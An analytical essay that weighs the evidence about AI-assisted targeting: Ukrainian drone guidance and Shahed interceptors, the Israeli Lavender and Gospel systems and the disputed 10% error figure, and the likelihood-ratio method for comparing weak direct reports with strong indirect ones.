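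Accounts of moving targets differ in the same way. VGI-9 can reportedly hit a target moving at up to 80 km/h, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that Ukraine's AI drones cannot reliably hit moving targets. Both could be true, because a maximum speed doesn't show how often a system hits its target. A system that once hit a car moving at 80 km/h on an open road may still miss most vehicles that turn behind trees.

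### How many drones have it?

In 2024 Ukraine bought nearly 2 million drones, of which about 10,000 (0.5%) definitely had AI guidance. Bondar warned that the true number might be much higher, and told Breaking Defense that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have it. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was using drones with AI or machine learning on a large scale.

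That judgement is now out of date. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that short-range FPV drones began to receive AI terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, and that spring they began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. The fixed-wing drones' success fits what the Ukrainian manufacturer had said a year earlier. Kakissis (2026) reported that October, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, that both Ukraine and Russia were using AI-powered drones.

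The share of drones with machine vision is much harder to establish. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision are in use, that more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones, and that the ministry's goal is to have the technology in 100% of drones on the front line. But it's unclear from the number of systems whether a few thousand drones have them or a few million. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, so even 100,000 drones with machine vision would be a small minority.

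Wider use should produce better evidence, because a module that fails one time in four will fail thousands of times, but little of this experience reaches the public. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) summarises the German newspaper Bild's analysis of strike videos from the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard. The videos show green boxes around possible targets, which is good evidence that crews near Pokrovsk had recognition software on their screens. But the corps chose which videos to publish, and armies rarely publish videos of misses.

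Jamming makes the selection worse. A drone that loses its radio link may also stop sending video, so its crew sees the result only if another drone is filming. The attacks that depend most on the software are therefore the most likely to leave no recording of the impact.

### Better crews, weaker jamming and long cables

Even a real rise in hits may have causes other than machine vision. Scarce modules may have gone first to the units with the best crews. Suppose that average crews hit 15% of the time, skilled crews 40%, and skilled crews with the module 75%. Comparing the last group with average crews would show a fivefold improvement, although the module less than doubled the skilled crews' hit rate. Commanders may instead give the modules to beginners, since operators can learn to use them in a day or less, and beginners' results would understate the module's effect.

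Newser adds that AI-guided drones are often less precise than a skilled human pilot. This is hard to reconcile with a hit rate of 70–80% for guided drones and 30–50% for skilled pilots, unless precision refers to where on the vehicle the drone hits. A good pilot with a working link may hit a tank's hatch, while the software hits the tank more often but not at a particular spot.

Changes in jamming could also raise the hit rate. Molloy, who interviewed 38 people in Ukraine and Australia, describes how FPV drones moved from two main radio bands in 2023 to a range of 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Jammers along the front can't cover the whole range, so an ordinary drone on an unusual frequency may get through. Ukraine's own jamming has also brought down or disrupted Ukrainian drones, and better coordination between units would help drones with or without machine vision.

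Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that gives the pilot a clear picture and full control all the way to the target, and jammers have no effect on them. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. If a unit adopted cables and machine vision in the same year, it would be unclear which had improved its results. Cables are a less convincing explanation for the figures in CSIS, which cover only drones with autonomous navigation.

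A trial could separate these causes. A unit would fit the module to a random half of its drones, have the same crews fly both halves against similar targets, count every launch, and have someone with no stake in the result judge the footage. The module costs about $50 to $100, so money is not the main obstacle. A commander may reasonably refuse to send the worse drone against a tank that is shooting at his soldiers, but the unit could run the trial on a test range with jammers and moving vehicles. None of the published success figures comes with results from such a trial.

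Terminal guidance probably helps. The mechanism is easy to understand, jamming is a real problem, and units have kept using the modules while Ukraine moved to mass production. The size of the improvement is much less certain, though a twofold improvement is more plausible than an eightfold one.

### Interceptors and the Shahed

Ukraine also uses machine vision against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. In June 2026 The New York Times described a test of the P1-Sun Long, an interceptor made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall. JL (2026) reposted the article in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. SkyFall trained the interceptor's software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. In the test, the software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and put a green square around it. The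 pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the software to follow it, let go of the controls, and pressed a button for the final attack.

The interceptor therefore recognises targets as well as tracking them, and a person checks the identification before the strike. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) gives the detection range as up to 800 metres. Recognising a Shahed is easier than finding a tank in a wood, because a Shahed has a distinctive triangular shape and usually appears against the sky, and because SkyFall had thousands of examples of Shaheds.

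SkyFall told the newspaper that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall. The blog's introduction repeats this as a fact about Ukraine without naming the company. UNITED24 Media (2026) also reports "dozens", described as confirmed interceptions, from SkyFall's presentation at an arms fair in Paris. Both reports come from the manufacturer, so they amount to one claim. If "dozens" meant 60 and "thousands" meant 3,000, AI would have assisted in 2% of the interceptions. The claim also omits the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

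The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, gave a larger number when he announced that another company's interceptor had shot down a Shahed in the Kharkiv region with 95% of the process automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* explains that the figure covers the process from launch to destruction. It measures how much of a successful interception the machine carried out and is not an accuracy rate.

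### A hit on the wrong object

A high hit rate can include many wrong strikes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with terminal guidance, and 75 of them hit the object their pilots chose. Six of those objects were inflatable decoys, three were civilian vans and one was a Ukrainian vehicle. The unit reports a hit rate of 75%, though only 65 drones hit a real enemy target. The table compares this case with one in which the pilots choose worse targets and one in which the guidance improves.

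| Per 100 drones | First case | Worse choices | Better guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on the chosen object | 75 | 75 | 90 |
| Hits on wrongly chosen objects | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Hits on real enemy targets | 65 | 45 | 78 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of hits that were correct | 87% | 60% | 87% |

Tripling the number of wrongly chosen targets would leave the hit rate at 75%, because the rate measures guidance, not identification. Better guidance raises the hit rate but also the number of wrong strikes, since a drone that has mistaken a van for a tank is then more likely to reach the van. The 70–80% from Ukraine also can't be compared with Maven's 60%, which measures how well it recognizes tanks.

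Whether guidance does more harm overall depends on how many guided drones the force launches. If the same pilots flew 100 drones by hand and hit 15 objects, two would be the wrong targets. With guidance, 100 drones produce ten wrong hits, but 20 drones produce the same 15 hits and two mistakes as the 100 flown by hand.

Some of the 25 misses could also be wrong strikes. The Lancet that flew into a debris pile would count as a miss even if the pile had been an occupied house. Measuring identification would require establishing what each drone struck, including the drones that missed, and whether it was a lawful target. The Ukrainian defence ministry does part of this for recognition software. Its developers keep a separate set of test images, with tanks under nets and in bushes, to check for false detections. CSIS describes the set but gives no results from it. It does give a false-alarm rate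 of 1.6% for a Ukrainian network of microphones used to detect drones and missiles.

Whether a wrong hit counts as a learned failure depends on its cause. If a pilot mistakes a decoy for a tank and VGI-9 flies the drone into it, the mistake is the pilot's. If ZIR labels the decoy as a tank and the pilot accepts the label, the learned system made the mistake and the pilot failed to catch it. Even a correct label may not prevent a wrong hit. ZIR can recognise a minivan, but soldiers and civilians both drive minivans, and a drone hunting supply vehicles far behind the front may meet both on the same road.

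SkyFall's test in the forest included two scenes that show how the division of work between pilot and software is changing. In one, a pilot marked points near a moving minivan, and the software shifted the aim onto the vehicle. This helps when a pilot's hand is unsteady, but if two vehicles were side by side, the software might choose the one the pilot did not intend. In the other, team members walked around the clearing pretending to be Russians. The software locked on to one of them, a Ukrainian colleague it had correctly detected as a person, and waited for the pilot to order a strike or stand down. The New York Times noted that telling friendly forces from enemy combatants "remains a major challenge".

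## How reliable are the reports about Lavender and other Israeli systems?

Developers of Ukrainian drones still struggle to make software distinguish enemy combatants from other people on camera. Israeli intelligence officers have described a program called Lavender that was meant to identify combatants in Gaza from surveillance records. The Israeli military denies having any such AI system. Nearly everything the public knows about Lavender comes from one investigation, and most later writing relies on the accounts of the same six anonymous officers.

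### What the six officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported the accounts of six officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked directly with AI that generated targets. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

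According to the officers, in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long check on each one. After 7 October it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and analysts could not research tens of thousands of them by hand. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them, although its own check had found errors in about 10% of cases.

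A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. He checked only that the person was a man, usually by voice, because the armed groups have no women. A program called Where's Daddy? then alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house, so the air force could bomb it.

The 20 seconds covered only the identity check. B. said a strike also depended on an examination of expected civilian harm. Other officers described that examination as loose, and two of them recalled fixed limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

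### From known militants to scores

According to the officers, Lavender's developers trained it on information about known operatives. The program picked out features that these people shared and then searched for the same features in the rest of the population. A 2021 book, which +972 attributes to the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, gives examples of features that a similar machine could use, though it doesn't mention Lavender. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

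In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. A spam filter usually learns from messages that people have labelled as either spam or harmless. In positive-unlabelled learning, developers have labelled examples of only one kind, here a small number of confirmed militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, including undiscovered militants, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It scores people by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants. Someone then chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

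Rehak studies Lavender from outside, through published journalism, so the name he gives its method is his interpretation, though it fits the officers' description well. The introduction to the interview fits that description less well. It describes Lavender as detecting people, vehicles and other objects in real time, which would be image recognition of the kind Maven performs, whereas the officers described a program that rates people from their records.

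Like the confidence reported by the US Air Force's experimental program, a score of this kind also isn't necessarily a probability. If 100 people each score 80, there may be 80 militants or 40 among them.

Loose labels in the training data make the scores less accurate. One officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which Hamas runs but whose staff he did not consider militants. He objected that such labels made Lavender more likely to select civilians. The false database entry at Minab endangered one building, but a false training example can affect thousands of people because the program learns from it how to identify militants. For example, a rescue worker may phone police stations at all hours and talk to many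 strangers in bombed districts. If the developers label him a militant, the program may raise the score of everyone with a similar pattern of calls.

The war probably made the features less useful for identifying militants. Moving house and changing phones might distinguish a militant in peacetime, but bombing forced most of Gaza's population to move, and one officer said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. If Lavender used features like those in the book, it faced a severe distribution shift.

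### What the military denied

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sent a long reply to the Guardian, the British newspaper that covered the story alongside +972. The IDF directly answered some of the officers' claims but did not address others.

| What the officers reported | What the military replied |
|---|---|
| Software rates how likely a person is to be a militant | The IDF uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one |
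| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | No figure, but the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| About 10% of the marks were wrong | No answer |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | No figure, but directives require an independent examination by an analyst |
| The army set fixed limits on civilian deaths per junior militant | Each target gets an individual assessment |
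| The air force used unguided bombs on junior militants | Most munitions used are guided, and unguided ones are standard in developed militaries |

The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. This first denial is the most important because it contradicts the officers' account of what the software does. If the military is right, Lavender may not be a learned system.

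Other parts of the reply are compatible with the officers' account. The officers complained that the army bombed suspects without confirming them, and they never said that the 37,000 people were confirmed operatives. A directive that requires an independent examination doesn't establish that analysts carried one out in October 2023. The military gave +972 a similar answer, calling its tools "auxiliary" and denying that a kill list existed.

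The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with a sentence that is missing from the copy on the IDF's website. In that sentence, the military called some of the newspaper's claims "baseless in fact" and said that others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and the law. It did not specify which claims belonged to each group.

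The military did not deny that Lavender exists (Nover, *Israel's lethal AI*). Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani responded to the reports on 7 April 2024, and UPI (2024) described him as defending the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that Israel has likened it to a glorified Excel sheet. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two sides, finds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides still dispute what the software calculates and how far officers relied on it.

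### How well the officers' accounts hold up

Fortune (2024) reports that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage adds less support than a second set of testimony would. The newspaper's clearest separate contribution was the reply it obtained from the military.

The six officers agree on the main points, but some details come from only a few of them. Four gave the figure of 37,000. The figure of 20 seconds comes from B.'s description of his own work, and others may have taken longer. One officer put the limit on civilian deaths at 20 and another put it at 15, while B. said it fell to five for a time before rising again. The rules may have changed from week to week, so these differences are not a reason to doubt the officers.

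The reports also disagree about dates, which matters more. An officer called E. told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another officer said the tracking programs didn't include everyone on those lists until a few weeks after that. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants was ending just as the unchecked lists came into use. E. may have known only part of the campaign or may have misremembered the dates. Until the dates are clear, nobody can say with confidence how many strikes followed from an unchecked score.

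Some of the officers defended the use of Lavender, which makes their accounts more believable, because they had little reason to exaggerate how few checks it involved. B. said that Lavender had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that checking every junior target was a waste of time in war.

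The best support for these reports comes from the military itself. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as Colonel Yoav, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. +972 obtained video and slides of the talk, which Israeli media had also covered at the time. Yoav described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. The army had used the system in the May 2021 fighting, when it helped find commanders of Hamas missile squads.

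Colonel Yoav's lecture is very hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it uses no AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. He may have been describing an earlier system, because he did not name Lavender and the officers said the army had developed it for the war that began in 2023. But the military's statement covered all its systems. It could still be accurate if the army had stopped using the earlier system, or if "identifies" and "predict" refer only to a final decision made without a person. The lecture supports the officers' account of scoring and thresholds, but not their account of hasty approval, because Colonel Yoav stressed that people make the decisions.

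Outside analysts mostly accept the general account but can't verify it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that a model like the Gospel, Israel's system for proposing buildings as targets, had a limited role. The author wrote that the Lavender reports had challenged many assumptions, but cautioned that nobody can fully judge them without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations, but it described how the tools "apparently" work, which shows that it had to infer some of this from outside.

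Even Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, disagrees with the more dramatic descriptions of Lavender. It classifies Lavender as a data processing system because people decide separately whether to strike. *The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting* (Andersin, 2025) similarly discusses it as a decision-support system.

### The check behind the 10%

The 10% figure comes from a check by the army. Intelligence staff reportedly took a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, examined them by hand, and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. That is a precision of 90%. The check did not measure recall, because it included only people Lavender had selected.

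The exact size of the sample is not public. If it was 300 and 30 of the marks were wrong, the error rate would be 10%, with a standard error of the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% range would be about 7% to 13%. At the same error rate, it would be about 6% to 14% with 200 people and 8% to 12% with 900. So if the sample was random, its size matters less than how the staff decided whether a mark was correct.

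The staff who checked Lavender's output relied on intelligence files, with no ground truth comparable to a patrol walking a valley and counting tanks. Those files may have contained some of the same phone records and social connections that had produced the scores. If both the program and the staff treated a phone call to a militant as incriminating, they would have made the same mistake, and the check would have counted it as a correct identification. The staff could also have wrongly rejected a real militant because his file was thin.

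The meaning of "affiliation" causes a larger problem. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and other officials as well as fighters. Abraham first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but later explains the other 10% as people who did not belong to its military wing, which is a narrower test. If, for example, the staff approved 270 of 300 names because the people had some tie to Hamas, but 45 of those were police officers or civil defence workers, only 225 would belong to the military wing and the error rate would be 25%. This is a practical concern because the staff may have used the same loose definition that the officer complained about in the training data.

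The check also did not test whether an attack would be lawful. The military's reply describes members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities as lawful targets. A tie to the Hamas government does not put someone in either category. Even when a man is a lawful target, the expected harm to his family can make a strike on his home unlawful. A score well short of certainty also leaves doubt about whether a person is a lawful target, and Stop Killer Robots says the law requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

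Finally, the result applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked "at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked changed constantly. He also said that when the definition of an operative was broader, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence personnel.

| Threshold | People marked | Militants among them | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
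|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 38% |

A check at a threshold of 90 would find an error rate of 10%. If the army then lowered the threshold to 70, the error rate would almost quadruple without any change to the software. The rate would be highest among the people added last, because only 9,000 of the 20,000 who score between 70 and 80 are militants.

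For the same reason, multiplying 37,000 by 10% doesn't reliably estimate how many people were wrongly marked. The result, 3,700, would be right only if the army had sampled the list at its peak, or at a threshold with the same error rate. B. described 37,000 as the peak, when the threshold was presumably low, so the error rate for that list may well have been higher than 10%.

### How an estimate became a fact

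Later writers often repeat the 10% without mentioning the check. Nover writes that Lavender is "known to have a 10% error rate". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among the factors that have expanded coercive power in Gaza. The army's 10% was the share of marks its staff judged wrong, not an error margin in the usual sense of the uncertainty around an estimate, such as the 7–13% range above.

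Down To Earth's *Lavender, Where’s Daddy and the ethics of AI-driven war* attributes an error rate of about 10% to "investigations", in the plural. It also says Lavender "routinely" flagged police, aid workers and people who shared a name with a militant. Abraham's similar list says "sometimes" and names civil defence workers instead of aid workers. Ynetnews keeps more of the original meaning by explaining that an intelligence unit reached the 90% figure after random sampling.

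Critics can cite the 10% error rate as proof that the army knowingly accepted thousands of wrong targets, while B. and his colleagues treated it as proof that the machine was usually right. Both arguments depend on an unpublished check by the organisation that wanted to use the system. The figure is still some evidence of what officers believed. If they thought one target in ten was wrong and continued without checking names individually, that is a serious finding about their conduct, even if the true rate was 5% or 30%.

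### Mistakes after the score

Many of the mistakes the officers described happened after Lavender had rated someone. B. said that a target often gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and that the army then bombed that person at home with his family. He said such cases made up most of the mistakes Lavender caused. But the score may have been correct for the phone's original owner. The error was in the link between phone and person, which can go out of date as the Minab database entry did.

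The voice check could catch some of these mistakes but not most. The officer would hear a woman and stop if a man had given his phone to his wife, but would continue if the man had given it to his brother. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 wrong targets among 980, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%.

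Abraham also reports cases in which the army bombed a target's house while he was away, because officers had not verified his location in real time. Small errors at each step add up. In an invented example, if Lavender marks 100 men as militants and is right about 90, nine in ten of those 90 still have their phones, and nine in ten of those are at home when the bomb falls, only about 73 of the 100 strikes reach the intended militant. Even a reliable figure for Lavender's accuracy would therefore not give the error rate for strikes.

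Only some of these mistakes would count as learned targeting failures. Giving a rescue worker a high score because his calls resemble a militant's is a clear example, if the officers' account is right. Striking the wrong person because a phone has changed hands is probably not one, and neither is striking an empty house. Officers mentioned all these kinds of mistake but gave no count of each. The strikes the report describes in most detail, such as the bombing of Al-Bureij refugee camp to kill the commander Ayman Nofal, were aimed at senior men, so they provide little evidence about the scores given to junior ones.

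### The Gospel and facial recognition

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets rather than people. The military has been more open about it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (December 2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel helped it identify enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research group, quoted a senior Israeli intelligence official who similarly promised great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants".

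The evidence about the Gospel is mostly about the number of targets. According to The Conversation, +972 reported that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory". The army announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That total doesn't show how many targets came from the Gospel or how many were wrong. Rehak says that much less is known about the Gospel than about Lavender. The reports about the Gospel are therefore good evidence that the military uses AI to propose targets, but weak evidence about how such systems fail.

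Facial recognition would be a closer comparison to self-driving cars, because it works from images. Ynetnews relays a 2024 New York Times report in which three anonymous Israeli intelligence officials confirmed that the security services use the technology in Gaza. Such software compares a face on camera with stored photographs and reports a match if the two are similar enough. Poor light, a blurred picture or a lower similarity threshold can produce a false match. When soldiers detain someone because of a match, they can check his documents against the record and discover a mistake. They lose that opportunity if he is killed in a strike on his home, so false matches that lead to arrests are probably better documented than wrong scores that lead to strikes.

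### Testimony from 2026

More officers have since come forward. Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years for their documentary *‘NAZA’*, which they introduced in an article of the same name. The title is the Israeli military's abbreviation for collateral damage, the harm a strike is expected to cause beyond its target.

The film makes it less likely that the 2024 account came from a handful of unusual witnesses, but it is not fully independent confirmation. Abraham reported the first investigation, the directors had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in earlier articles, and the Guardian co-produced the film. If all six of the original officers are among the 24, at most 18 are new. The soldiers also remain anonymous, understandably given the risk of retaliation, so outsiders cannot check what they were in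 a position to see.

Israeli officials condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, so their criticism doesn't establish whether its details are accurate. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* argues more specifically that calculating civilian harm in advance is not evidence of targeting civilians, since the law requires commanders to estimate it. It also points out that the 2024 investigation itself described such estimates as a condition for strikes. That is a fair correction to any claim that a Lavender score led directly to a strike, but it doesn't answer the officers who said that the permitted harm was very high. The article's expert, Matías Rott, explains how AI can help planners choose a weapon and an angle of attack that spare neighbouring buildings, but this doesn't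 show how officers used it in 2023.

Abraham and Szor argue that killing civilians was intentional policy and that a target's presence in a house was often incidental, which would change how much Lavender's errors matter. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the related argument that even a more precise system lets an army carry out far more attacks. Error rates can't show whether the policy was intentional, because that depends on orders and motives. But the officers' description supports the narrower point that many civilians could die even when Lavender's scores were correct.

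One of the 2024 officers, A., gave the example of a Hamas operative at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes like that, each killing the marked man and ten relatives, and 10 of the men are civilians whom Lavender marked by mistake. The strikes kill 1,100 people, 1,010 of them civilians. The mistaken marks account for 110 of the civilian deaths, and the other 900 are relatives of men whom Lavender identified correctly.

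## How should a weak direct report be weighed against a strong indirect one?

An anonymous officer's description of a failing target recognition program is direct evidence about targeting but may be wrong, while a federal investigation of a self-driving car crash is probably right but is only indirect evidence. Probability theory offers a way to compare such different kinds of evidence on one scale.

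### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so it doesn't help. The higher the ratio, the more the evidence supports the hypothesis. Someone's odds on the hypothesis after seeing the evidence should be their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

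The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from criminal trials. Blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5% of people unconnected with the crime would match by coincidence. The person who left the blood would certainly match, so a match is 20 times as likely if the blood is the defendant's as if it isn't (1 ÷ 0.05). If there was a 1% chance before the match that the blood was the defendant's, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A hypothesis that was very unlikely to begin with can therefore remain unlikely despite strong evidence.

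Let H be the hypothesis that learned target recognition in weapons often fails under distribution shift. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

### A report from a doubtful source

Suppose a news story quotes a source who says that a recognition program failed in unfamiliar terrain. The source may have seen the results, or may be repeating a rumour. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes a simple model of this situation, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whatever the truth is. The news example differs slightly from this model, because even a well-informed source may have seen an untypical program.

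Suppose the source is informative with probability 0.6. An informative source reports failure with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. An uninformative source reports failure with probability 0.8 either way.

- If H is true, the probability of the report is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86.
- If H is false, it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

The likelihood ratio is 0.86 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.3. Someone who gave H a probability of 50% should now give it about 69%. The ratio would be 9 if the source were certainly informative, but doubt about the source lowers it.

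The ratio also depends on how often an uninformative source would report failure. The figure of 0.8 suits a source with a grudge, or a press that prefers stories about failure, but an official promoting a programme would tend to report success. If an uninformative official would report failure only 10% of the time, and the other figures stay the same, an admission of failure has a ratio of 5.8. This is a reason to give more weight to an Air Force general's account of his own service's failed test than to an anonymous complaint, even though each is one person's word.

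### A well-investigated crash

Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2024) describe an approach, developed by Schum, that separates a report from the event it reports. A reader of a crash investigation has to ask whether driving systems have the fault that investigators describe. Because the evidence is about driving, the reader then has to take an extra step and ask what that fault implies about targeting software.

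Suppose the investigation finds a real fault 95% of the time and reports a non-existent one 5% of the time. Suppose also that driving systems show the fault with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false. The second probability is well above zero because driving software may be brittle even if targeting software isn't.

- If H is true, the probability of the finding is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.
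- If H is false, it is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

The ratio is about 1.9. Perfect crash data would raise it only to 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2. The investigators' reliability hardly matters at this point, because the ratio is limited by how well crash findings transfer to targeting. The table shows how each of the two ratios changes with the assumption that affects it most.

| Evidence | Assumption | Likelihood ratio |
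|---|---|---|
| Military report | Source informative with probability 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Military report | Source informative with probability 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Military report | Source informative with probability 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Crash investigation | Fault in cars has probability 0.6 if H is false | 1.3 |
| Crash investigation | Fault in cars has probability 0.4 if H is false | 1.9 |
| Crash investigation | Fault in cars has probability 0.2 if H is false | 3.3 |

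The military report is slightly stronger evidence on the original figures, but the two ratios would be almost equal if the source were informative with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6. The calculation is more useful for showing what to find out next: who the military report's source is and what they saw, and, for the crash, how closely targeting software resembles driving software.

### Many reports, few sources

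More crash investigations can't raise the driving ratio above 2, because they are all evidence about cars. Physicists face a similar limit with Hawking radiation. Theory predicts that black holes emit it, but nobody can detect it from Earth, so physicists study laboratory systems that imitate black holes. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti and colleagues calculated that the support from such experiments levels off and that, on plausible starting assumptions, even an extraordinarily large range of them would not be conclusive.

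Military reports have no such ceiling if they are independent. Two with a ratio of 2.3 multiply to about 5, and five multiply to about 59. The sources must be independent given the hypothesis, as Haenni and Hartmann assume in their model, meaning that once the truth about H is fixed, one source's report doesn't make another's more or less likely. Five articles that repeat the same officer's statement are not independent, so their combined ratio is still 2.3.

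Courts have made the mistake of treating related evidence as independent. Sally Clark, a British mother, lost two baby sons, and a paediatrician testified that the chance of one such death from natural causes in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He multiplied the figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. But a genetic or environmental cause could have affected both children. The jury convicted her of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. Readers could make a similar error with much of the writing about Lavender and Maven, because dozens of articles depend on six officers for Lavender and largely on one reporter for Maven.

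A military report and a crash investigation usually have separate origins, so multiplying their likelihood ratios is more reasonable. The result is a little over 4, which would raise an even chance to about 81%. But if a source says that targeting software fails in snow, and their only basis is having read about self-driving cars in snow, their report adds nothing to the crash evidence.

### How medicine marks down indirect evidence

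Doctors often have to choose between poor studies of patients like their own and good studies of different patients. Many medical reviewers use the GRADE system, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system treats indirect evidence. Reviewers specify the patients, treatment, alternative treatment and outcome they want to know about, and compare these with what the studies covered. If a mismatch is likely to change the size of the effect substantially, they lower the rating by one level, or sometimes two.

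Under this system, indirect evidence can be rated above direct evidence. One review team compared mechanical and biological heart valves in patients on dialysis for kidney failure. People with mechanical valves need long-term anticoagulants, which can cause bleeding. Studies that compared the valves in dialysis patients provided only very low-certainty evidence about some kinds of bleeding, so the team turned to five randomised trials of warfarin, an anticoagulant, in other groups of patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin as with a placebo. The team lowered its rating of this evidence because the patients were different, but still rated it as moderate-certainty evidence that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

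Good trials can also lose nearly all their relevance. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from Covid-19. The part of the virus that the antibodies bind to then changed in the Omicron variant, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised this variant much less well. The guideline panel had no studies of the antibodies from the period of the new variants, but it considered the laboratory evidence about this one step in the mechanism enough to recommend strongly against using them.

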